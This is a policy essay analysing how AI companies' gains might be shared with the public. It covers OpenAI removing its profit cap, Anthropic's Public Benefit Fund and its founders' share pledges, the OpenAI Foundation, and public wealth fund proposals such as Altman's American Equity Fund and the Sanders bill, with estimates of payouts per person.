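After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the non-profit in control, but it went ahead with removing the cap. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said easier access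 to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do".

Altman's remark about many AGI companies could mean that competition will keep any single company's profit down, so the cap would rarely take effect and the public would lose little without it. It could also mean that a company with a cap can't raise money when its rivals offer unlimited returns. Both readings fit his letter, although the December statement clearly supports the second.

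Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argued against the first reading. If OpenAI no longer expected trillion-dollar profits, investors would have no reason to care about the caps. But investors reportedly pushed to remove the caps, so they must have seen some appreciable chance of reaching them. Obsolete found it hard to believe that complexity bothered investors more than the caps did.

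This is a good argument, though the newer investors' complaint about Microsoft suggests that complexity mattered somewhat. The Microsoft figures also strengthen the case against Altman's explanation, because a cap of seven times the investment can take effect even at a very successful company with many competitors. The number of rivals is a reason to doubt that first-round investors would collect far more than 100 times their money, but it does little to show that the later, lower caps had become pointless.

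### What the non-profit gave up

OpenAI completed the reorganisation, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The non-profit gave up its old rights for its 26% stake. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the stake at about $130 billion and stressed that the non-profit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The non-profit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

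The attorneys general could have challenged the change in court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, focused on the priority of safety over profit, the non-profit's control of the company, and fair treatment of the non-profit, both financially and in access to OpenAI's technology. Her office hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyse the deal. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced that he had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose.

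Neither state required OpenAI to keep a cap. In the memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025), Bonta agreed not to object, partly on the basis that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the non-profit. This treats the right to profits above the cap as an asset that the non-profit could exchange for another of similar value. Critics saw the cap as a promise to the public about what would happen if OpenAI succeeded far beyond expectations, and a financially fair exchange could still break that promise.

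In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and public-interest advocates, welcomed many of the concessions. The 26% stake was also worth more than the roughly $30 billion reportedly under discussion that January. But the group thought it unlikely that the non-profit had received fair value. It could not be sure, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or how many shares the warrant would bring.

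To see what was at stake, suppose the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, a figure invented here for lack of the real one. The table leaves out the warrant, any dilution from later share sales, and the non-profit's small direct stake in the old company, reportedly about 2%.

| Total eventually paid to all owners | Non-profit's part with the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% of shares |
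|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the non-profit at about $1.35 trillion. Below that, it does better with shares. It does far worse with them in a windfall, when a post-labour economy would most need the money. The warrant may make up some of the difference, though Not For Private Gain raised the concern that it also gives the non-profit a reason to favour speed over caution.

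Because of the annual increases in the caps, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still paid the public very little. If all the caps had risen by 20% a year, the $1 trillion would have become $6.2 trillion after ten years and $15.4 trillion after fifteen. In the bottom row, the non-profit would then have received $3.8 trillion if the profits arrived after ten years, and nothing if they arrived after fifteen.

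Taylor's point about timing is the best defence of the exchange. The shares have value now, whereas profits above the cap might have arrived decades later or not at all. The old non-profit was also not much of an organisation. At the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees it had, or grants it had made, before March 2026. A charity that wants to do something before AGI arrives might reasonably prefer the shares.

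It's less clear that anyone bargained hard on the non-profit's behalf. Its board, which included Altman, had to approve removing the cap, and nearly all of its directors went on to sit on the new company's board too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A year later, nine of the non-profit's 11 directors were also directors of the company, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*.

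### Rivals, investors and founders

OpenAI's profit cap is the clearest case of an AI company withdrawing a commitment to share its gains before the commitment fell due. OpenAI had promised that the public would receive everything above a limit. It dropped that promise, though the non-profit got something valuable in return. Competition, investors' bargaining power and the founders' own interests are all possible explanations, and they are hard to separate because all three pushed toward removing the cap.

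The evidence is strongest for investors. They made the price they paid conditional on removing the cap, and according to press reports cited by Obsolete, investors in two rounds could demand back $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed deadlines for ending non-profit control. Earlier investors also stood to gain. The non-profit's stake implied a value of about $500 billion for the whole company in October 2025, so anyone who had bought in at a valuation below $5 billion would already have made 100 times their money on paper, ignoring dilution.

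OpenAI raised more than $10 billion under the capped structure, so the cap did not make fundraising impossible. Four months after dropping the cap, the company announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). OpenAI was a much bigger business by then, so the comparison can't show how much the cap would have reduced the new investment.

Rivals' spending raised the amount OpenAI needed to keep up, and companies such as Anthropic and xAI offered investors ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. Most of the evidence that competition mattered comes from OpenAI, which had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to a less flattering one. The explanation is still plausible, because a lab with no serious competitor could have built its data centres more slowly and insisted that investors accept the cap. But competition was not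 the only reason OpenAI needed capital. Altman also cited demand for ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not fully meet, and training bigger models would have been expensive even without rivals.

Microsoft's board memo included the 20% annual increase in the cap by January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and well before OpenAI began to talk about a world of many AGI companies. The increase looks more like a condition of one large investor's funding than a response to a crowded market. OpenAI later removed the cap entirely, when it needed far more capital and investors had several other labs to choose from.

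Lévesque, a law professor writing for the AI Now Institute, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that financial interest prevailed at all three despite their different legal structures. She attributed this largely to the cost of training and running AI. If the same thing happened at companies with different founders, the character of OpenAI's leaders probably doesn't fully explain what happened there. Her comparison can't separate the effect of rivals from that of investors, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic face both.

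The founders' interest is real but harder to weigh. OpenAI had capped employees' returns too, so its staff had something to gain from the change. The plan reported in September 2024 would have given Altman shares for the first time, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to restructure as for-profit, giving Sam Altman equity stake* (2024). Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in court over a stake worth about $30 billion. They wanted to show that the founders had turned a charity into a source of private wealth.

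The trial did not settle whether they had, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. He was not a neutral critic, since he owned a competing lab and testified that he had supported a for-profit arm. Asked whether capped profits were compatible with OpenAI's original promises, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune (2026)).

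Personal gain would have been a reason to drop the cap at any time after 2019, so it is a poor explanation for the timing of OpenAI's move. By late 2024, the company wanted sums that only a few investors could provide, and those investors had made their terms clear. The founders may have been glad to accept those terms.

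## Company shares set aside for the public

When OpenAI dropped its profit cap, its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, received shares. A year later, on 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its own shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Such stakes can't simply be added together as money on its way to the public, because the cost falls on different people in each case. A company that issues shares to a fund dilutes all its shareholders. Founders and staff who pledge shares give up their own wealth, if they keep their pledges. The OpenAI Foundation gave up its old rights in exchange for its shares, so they weren't a gift.

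### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic wrote in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that the fund might make large donations to non-profits or "direct distributions to specific populations". Its main example was the labour market, where it thought "bolder approaches may be needed" beyond its existing $200 million for research.

Eight days later, the company published its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), from a website built with Anthropic's Claude, compares the two documents line by line. By the time of the S-1, Anthropic had contributed 846,840,960 shares, or 5% of its fully diluted total on 30 June, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these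 shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally no vote.

The announcement said the 5% was "subject to stockholder approval". Anthropic did not mention a vote in the S-1, and it isn't publicly known whether one took place. The omission doesn't mean much, because shareholders of a private Delaware company can approve something by written consent, without a meeting. Anthropic reported the contribution to the regulator as complete, so it probably had any approval it needed by then.

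The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so it could switch between different kinds of giving. A charity has to serve a charitable purpose, which could make it awkward to pay, say, every bookkeeper in a state whether or not they are poor. But this form also means that Anthropic still owns the shares through a subsidiary, so for accounting purposes they don't count as outstanding while the fund holds them. Other shareholders will bear the cost when the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

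Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what the fund pays and to whom, and it may donate, transfer or sell the shares. The company promised in October to publish more about that structure "in the coming months". On 23 November, after the final prospectus and the share sale, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet published these details or announced a timetable for payments.

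Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found in the final prospectus that four of the company's seven directors are elected by the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company. This makes the board more likely to pay something out, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a right to be paid. Anthropic's shareholders might be able to sue over a misleading prospectus, but they would gain if the fund gave away less.

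Anthropic also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country, though it did not repeat this in the S-1. The promise covers only the fund, so the rest of the company can spend on politics. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### What the shares are worth

At the offer price of $83, the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each US resident. Anthropic could pay that only once. If the fund instead paid out 4% of its value each year, it would have about $2.8 billion a year, or about $8 per resident. Divided among the roughly 27 million US jobs that OpenAI considers at high risk of automation, that would be a little over $100 per job. The same money could pay about 234,000 people $1,000 a month, the amount used in the OpenResearch trial.

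Canelakes still counted 846.8 million shares after the listing, so the company does not appear to have split its shares since the S-1. A split would not have changed the fund's percentage anyway.

Dilution has already reduced that percentage a little. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026) and announced two days later that the underwriters had bought another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026). Private buyers, mostly chip and cloud companies, bought $26 billion worth alongside the offering, or about 313 million shares if they paid the offering price. Adding these to the June total gives about 18.4 billion shares, of which the fund holds 4.6%. The figure is closer to 4.4% if the June total leaves out the fund's shares, which Anthropic issued later.

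Anthropic's board may also add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The first milestone is therefore $124.50. To reach it, the shares must close above that price on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. This prevents a brief spike from triggering a large gift. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, so the first addition can't come before spring 2027.

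The table shows the most the fund could hold at each milestone, assuming the company starts with 18.4 billion shares, the board always adds the full 2%, and Anthropic issues no other shares.

| Share price | Value of Anthropic (trillions) | Fund's largest possible stake | Value of stake (billions) | 4% payout per US resident, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $1.5 | 4.6% | $70 | $8 |
| $124.50 | $2.3 | 6.5% | $151 | $18 |
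| $186.75 | $3.6 | 8.3% | $297 | $35 |
| $280.13 | $5.5 | 10.1% | $552 | $64 |

Unlike the Windfall Clause, the fund gains when the share price rises, even if Anthropic reports no profit. It would also receive about 12% of the increase in the company's value between the first and last rows, more than its original 5%.

However, the board can skip every one of these additions, and the original shares alone would then be worth about $237 billion at the highest price in the table. More than half of the $552 billion therefore depends on decisions the board doesn't have to make. $64 a year is also very little to live on, even though Anthropic would by then be worth $5.5 trillion.

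The 5% still ranks as a pledge on the scale of execution. Anthropic has moved the shares, which goes further than most pledges, but a funded programme needs stated terms, and nobody yet knows who can apply or for what. The later additions are weaker commitments because Anthropic has promised only to consider them.

News coverage has sometimes credited the fund with spending that came from elsewhere. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) lists the $200 million for labour research as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic committed that money in June, four months before it announced the fund. In November, the company pledged $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other groups. A spokesperson said this gift did not come from the fund either.

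### How Anthropic reaches "roughly 20%"

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the new 5% fund and existing pledges would together direct "roughly 20%" of its shares to the public good. The co-founders had already pledged 80% of their shares, and about half the staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge.

The company did not break the 20% down, but other figures give a rough breakdown. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts the seven co-founders' combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares. Faisal, summarising TechCrunch estimates, reports that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company's match would add about $53 billion, both at around $95 a share.

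| Part | Shares (millions) | Percentage of June 2026 total | Value at $83 (billions) | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 5.0% | $70 | Pledge, with shares set aside |
| Co-founders' pledges | 1,352 | 8.0% | $112 | Pledge |
| Staff pledges | 242 | 1.4% | $20 | Pledge |
| Company match | 558 | 3.3% | $46 | Funded programme |
| Total | 2,999 | 17.7% | $249 | |

The missing two percentage points may be gifts that staff and founders have already made, or pledges that these estimates leave out.

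The co-founders' pledges are the largest part of the shares set aside and the easiest to withdraw. Canelakes quotes the S-1, in which Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the recipients, amounts or dates. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

There are some reasons to expect the co-founders to keep their word. They made the promise when Anthropic was founded, long before the shares were worth much, and have repeated it since, including in the S-1. After giving, each would still have about $4 billion at the offer price. They would also keep their say in the company, since a co-founder can give away 98% of their stake and keep a vote in the body through which the founders control most shareholder decisions. However, Benjamin Soskis, a historian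 of philanthropy, said in an interview shortly after the listing that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

Anthropic's programme to match employees' share pledges is further along. The company gives three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. It recorded a $541 million expense for the programme in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes this kind of non-cash charge as a cost to shareholders, because the company pays in shares.

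Matching employees' donations may also help Anthropic compete for staff. An engineer who wants to give away a lot of money can give up to four times as much by working there as by earning the same shares at a company with no match. If this attracts people whom rivals also want to hire, that benefit offsets part of the programme's cost. A profit cap on employees' shares, which OpenAI once had, would be more likely to deter such people.

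Even so, the money will take time to reach anyone. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction now and choose the charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay in them for years.

Much of the money will probably go to causes unrelated to lost work. Staff choose the charities, and the people Pollard interviewed expect global health, extreme poverty, animal welfare and AI safety to benefit. These may well be better uses of it, since a thousand dollars matters more to a family in extreme poverty than to most Americans who lose an office job. But "the public good" covers much more than support for people whose work AI has replaced, so the 20% shouldn't be counted as a reserve for a post-labour economy.

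One smaller gift is closer to that purpose because it would give people assets of their own, as universal basic capital would. Pollard reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. Elon Musk similarly pledged in a social media post to give every American child a share of his SpaceX stock (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*).

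### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a much stronger legal position. It is a separate charity, it owns its shares outright, and a state attorney general can take it to court if it misuses them. If only the $110 billion funding round of February 2026 has diluted its 26% stake, the stake is now about 23%. At the $852 billion valuation reported in June 2026, that would be worth roughly $190 billion, nearly three times as much as Anthropic's fund at its offer price.

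The Foundation's warrant could add to this. Like Anthropic's milestones, it gives the public-interest body more shares if the company does extremely well. But the Foundation has a contractual right to its extra shares, whereas Anthropic's fund depends on the board's goodwill.

When OpenAI completed its reorganisation, it announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to technical protection against the risks of AI, with no deadline. Neither area provides income for people who lose work. In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, on subjects including jobs and the economic effects of AI. That minimum is about half of one per cent of the estimated value of its stake, while a 4% payout would be more than $7 billion a year.

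The Foundation has given out some money. In December 2025, it announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 American non-profits, many of them local groups. The grants were worth about 0.03% of the value of its shares at the time. Nadella seems to have overlooked them when he testified that he knew of no grants before March 2026. The Foundation's holdings are legally secure, its $25 billion is a pledge, and the December grants reached the final stage of execution.

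The Foundation may have good reasons to start slowly. It had almost no staff, and giving away billions of dollars well is difficult. Most of its wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded, which makes them harder to sell. But it would need to spend far faster to make much difference to a labour market that changed within a few years.

Both labs faced more pressure to explain themselves as they prepared to sell shares to the public. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that the two companies had begun sketching ways to share their wealth and described this as imperative, given what AI could do to people's livelihoods.

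### Philanthropy or redistribution?

Bella DeVaan, who studies the donations of the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, doubts that any AI company will voluntarily set aside enough for everyone affected. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told the Associated Press in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). She was responding to Anthropic's earlier giving, four months before the company announced the fund, but her argument also applies to the fund. She thinks the public should decide what AI companies owe and wants stricter regulation.

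She has a point about who decides. Under a tax-funded basic income, a person who qualifies can demand the payment, and voters can replace the government that sets the amount. Nobody can demand anything from Anthropic's fund, and although the OpenAI Foundation has legal duties as a charity, no individual displaced worker has a claim on it.

The amounts are also small compared with ordinary taxes. The US federal corporate tax takes $21 of every $100 of profit, before deductions. A fund with 5% of the shares has a claim on about $4 of the remaining $79. Raising the tax rate by about four percentage points would therefore bring in as much from Anthropic as the fund is entitled to, and would also apply to its competitors.

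Anthropic's answer is mostly that the fund can try things that neither a charity nor the company could easily do, and can act quickly because it doesn't have to wait for Congress. It could also pay people outside the United States, including in countries that have no frontier lab to tax. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Associated Press in the same story that the company might make choices that conflict with its commercial interests and would be open with investors about them. OpenAI also gives speed as one of its arguments for its Foundation.

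Anthropic also presents the fund as an alternative to enriching its executives. It points out that technology companies often give their leaders larger share awards as the company grows, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. This claim has some support. SpaceX's awards to Musk could be worth $650 billion or more, Gerut reports, if he meets targets that include a colony on Mars. Dario and Daniela Amodei's 2026 awards would be worth about $505 million each if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion. These awards are still very large, but far smaller than the fund.

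These replies are good reasons to have the fund, but they don't answer DeVaan's objection. A fund can be flexible and fast and still give outsiders a say in how it spends money. Anthropic could appoint independent trustees, publish a minimum annual payout, or give up its power to take the shares back. The governance terms it has promised will show whether it chooses to do any of these.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". So far, the fund has not cost Anthropic much. A month after announcing it, the company sold shares at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, and raised a record amount. Investors could see that a 5% gift would reduce their part of the company by about a twentieth, which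 is less than the share price fell on its second day of trading.

Anthropic set aside shares worth $70 billion while competing hard for capital, and investors still paid more than it had asked. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that competition rules out generosity. But Anthropic's investors accepted a small percentage that remains under the company's control, whereas OpenAI's investors objected to a binding cap. The sale doesn't show how Anthropic's investors would have reacted to a binding promise of 20% or 30%.

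## Public wealth funds

Anthropic's board controls the fund that the company set up for the public, whereas the state would decide what happens to the shares in a public wealth fund. Altman proposed such a fund in 2021. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump were all talking about giving Americans a stake in the AI industry. They disagreed about how large it should be and whether the companies should have any choice. As far as the public record shows, no frontier lab had handed over any shares by early December.

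### Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway both built their funds with oil money, but they use the returns quite differently.

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a Permanent Fund. A state-owned corporation invests the money, and the legislature can spend the earnings but not the principal. Residents, including children, have received a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000. The fund then held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, so the dividend was less than 1% of the amount held per resident. Most of what the legislature takes from the fund now pays for public services. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature decides the dividend each year, so residents can't insist on a larger one.

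Norway's government puts its oil revenue into a public wealth fund, which the central bank invests abroad. The government spends roughly the expected return, about 3% a year, through the national budget, so citizens benefit through public services and lower taxes rather than cheques. According to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026), the fund dates from 1990, owns shares in thousands of companies and holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen.

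The United States has had public wealth funds since the mid-19th century, when Texas created the first one to pay for schools out of land sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico still use their funds mainly for education.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

Alaska and Norway controlled their oil before any company pumped it, and could charge for access. Private investors already own the AI labs, so a government that wants a share has to buy it, persuade the owners to give it away, or take it through a tax.

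Sanders answers that AI is also a public resource, because it is built on humanity's collective knowledge and the work of millions of creative people. This is a serious moral argument for sharing the proceeds, but it doesn't establish how large the public's share should be or give the government the legal title to AI that Alaska had to its oil.

Norway invests a surplus, but the United States already spends more than it collects. As Zuckerman points out, economists on both left and right have warned that the country would have to borrow to buy the shares, so the public would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt.

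Oil also brings in cash, which Norway uses to buy other assets so that it depends less on oil. By contrast, a fund that received AI shares would start with all its wealth in one industry and little of it in cash. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay on the Sanders bill, observes that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits. The fund could sell shares to raise money, but every sale would reduce the public's stake.

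Finally, unlike an oil field, a company can try to move to another country, and Altman had to address this in his proposal.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would shift power from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. He proposed taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen through an American Equity Fund.

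Each year, companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade, which is almost exactly the figure his assumptions produce.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 (trillions) | $50 | $30 | $80 |
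| Value after ten years, if both double (trillions) | $100 | $60 | $160 |
| Value after a 15% fall caused by the tax (trillions) | $85 | $51 | $136 |
| Levy at 2.5% (trillions) | $2.13 | $1.28 | $3.40 |
| Levy per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

To reach this amount, the fund would have to pay out everything it collected each year. It would therefore work more like a tax with an annual dividend than like Norway's fund, which keeps its capital. Adults could still build wealth of their own, because part of the payment would come in company shares.

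The estimate is slightly generous. Altman counted the value of all US companies, although he meant to tax only the larger ones. He also suggested applying the full rates only once GDP had grown by 50% after the law passed. Growth of that size had taken 13 years up to 2019, so a full payment within ten years depends on the economy growing faster than it had before.

A company could pay most simply by issuing new shares worth 2.5% of its value every year. Someone who owned the whole company at the start would own about 78% of it after ten years and 61% after twenty. Altman accepted that the tax must be much lower than companies' average growth rate, so that the owners' smaller share would still usually grow in value.

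Altman preferred a levy in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. A levy in shares also addresses a weakness of the Windfall Clause, under which a company could spend all its revenue on data centres and owe nothing. To stop companies from leaving the country to escape the levy, he suggested a test based on how much of their revenue came from America. He was more worried that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, since a company that holds less cash is worth less and would owe less.

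Altman described the plan as a conversation starter, and OpenAI never committed to it, but it was far more specific than most of what the labs have published since. He thanked Anthropic co-founders Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, among others, for reading drafts, along with Cullen O'Keefe, who was lead author on the Windfall Clause. People at what became rival labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, were discussing who should own the gains from AI at least five years before either sold shares to the public.

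### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI returned to the idea in its April 2026 policy paper, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares today. It would hold diversified, long-term assets in both AI companies and other firms that use AI. Its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens".

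Holding a broad range of assets is sensible because nobody knows whether the profits from AI will go mostly to the labs, to chip makers, or to the banks and retailers that use AI to cut their costs. A broad fund would receive something in each case. It would also spread stock market gains more widely, since the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares, according to Gardels.

But OpenAI did not specify where the fund's first assets would come from. It wrote that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to "seed" the fund. Tech Policy Press criticised the mechanisms as vague. The published description also gives no size for the fund, no annual payout and no rule about whether the fund must preserve its capital, so citizens can't estimate what their stake would be worth.

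Altman had already proposed an annual levy, paid in shares, in 2021. At the $852 billion valuation reported in 2026, it would have cost OpenAI's shareholders about $21 billion a year, although private companies could have postponed payment for a while. The fund is still only an idea, and OpenAI may have left out the rate because it wanted a discussion rather than a finished plan, which is how it described the document. It also had much more to lose from naming a precise rate than it did in 2021.

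### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. Fortune puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, and a 5% annual dividend could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

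The tax would fall on ownership, and a company would owe it whether or not it made a profit. If a company with 100 shares paid by issuing new ones, it would have to issue another 100 for the public to own half. The existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own only half as much of the company.

Google and Meta have large businesses besides AI. The bill would require such companies to separate their AI business from the rest, so that the public would get its stake in the AI business.

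Sanders wants the public to have a say in how the companies behave as well as a share of the money. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could block decisions that it thought would hurt Americans. Sanders said the public must have the ability to "slow it down". The *Washington Examiner* article *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* stressed how much power seven people would have over a new industry and the wider economy.

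### OpenAI's 5% and the White House

OpenAI favoured a much smaller contribution. In July, Tom's Hardware summarised a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested that AI labs give 5% of their shares to a public fund. He had reportedly discussed the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and had spoken with Sanders in recent weeks. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and any deal might need an act of Congress.

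The plan depended on other companies joining, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, and none had indicated that it would. An arrangement that covers every lab would put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than giving up shares on its own. It also lets OpenAI support the principle without giving up any shares unless its rivals agree. In October, Anthropic set aside the same percentage without waiting for other companies, though for a fund it controls.

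It's unclear how firmly Altman supported the 5% transfer. OpenAI declined to comment on the Financial Times report, and Cameron cites a later Washington Sun story that Altman had privately denied such a plan. If the Financial Times report is right, the idea reached the second stage of execution, a proposal to government, but the reported denial is a reason not to count it as a pledge. Even a completed transfer would have been modest by Altman's earlier standard, since the 2021 levy would have taken about as much in two years.

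Trump's interest surprised people more than Sanders's did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that Trump told reporters on 5 June that making the public "a partnership in this revolution" would be "a beautiful thing". He also planned to meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public". The main difference, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) noted, was that Trump was discussing voluntary stakes while Sanders wanted a compulsory tax. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for Trump's idea.

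Trump had not settled on a plan by autumn. When TIME asked him about a national stake in an October interview, quoted by Cameron, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." By then, his administration had taken shares in many other companies. CBS News put the number at 41 on 1 December, in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). Attention had by that time moved to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Trump told the New York Post in November that he had thought about a stake in Nvidia. But Faisal's *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (2026) reports that he had not yet discussed one with the company, and that nobody had disclosed its size or how the government would pay for it.

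Government ownership is only part of a public wealth fund. The government's 9.9% stake in Intel, acquired in August 2025, may make money for the Treasury, but citizens are paid only if the government decides to pay them. Trump has promised that the public will become "very rich" but has not explained how the money would reach them.

The Sanders bill was still a proposal when Cameron wrote about it in October. Unless both chambers pass it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The argument over public ownership will probably continue after that. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how they might use government stakes for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind. No agreement to transfer OpenAI's shares is publicly known.

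Polling is thin, but Cawley (2026), in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, reported in July that support for a compulsory 50% transfer was growing among US employees. That suggests Sanders's idea appeals to people beyond his usual supporters. But employees are only part of the electorate, and people who like the idea of a public stake might not support the commission, or accept losses in their own retirement savings if AI shares fell.

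### What $7 trillion would pay

A $7 trillion fund would hold roughly $20,000 for each of about 345 million US residents. If it paid out 4% of its value a year, a rate meant to leave the capital roughly intact after inflation, each person would receive about $800 a year. At Sanders's 5%, the payment would be just over $1,000.

A typical full-time American worker earns about $60,000 a year, so $800 is less than four days' pay. A family of four would receive $3,200, which would help with rent or a car repair but would not replace a lost salary.

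The table compares the proposals with Norway's fund. The second row is based on an assumed total value of $14 trillion for the companies covered by the Sanders bill, since half of their value would be $7 trillion.

| Fund | Assets per person | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI ($42.6 billion) | $123 | $5 |
| 5% of all companies in the Sanders bill ($700 billion) | $2,000 | $81 |
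| 50% of those companies ($7 trillion) | $20,300 | $812 |
| Norway's fund, per Norwegian citizen | $390,000 | $15,600 |

A full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays about $15,000 a year. A fund paying out 4% a year would need around $130 trillion to give every US resident that much, more than 18 times Sanders's estimate. Norway's fund is roughly large enough per person, but the country has been saving since the 1990s, has fewer than six million people and collected a large part of the value of its oil.

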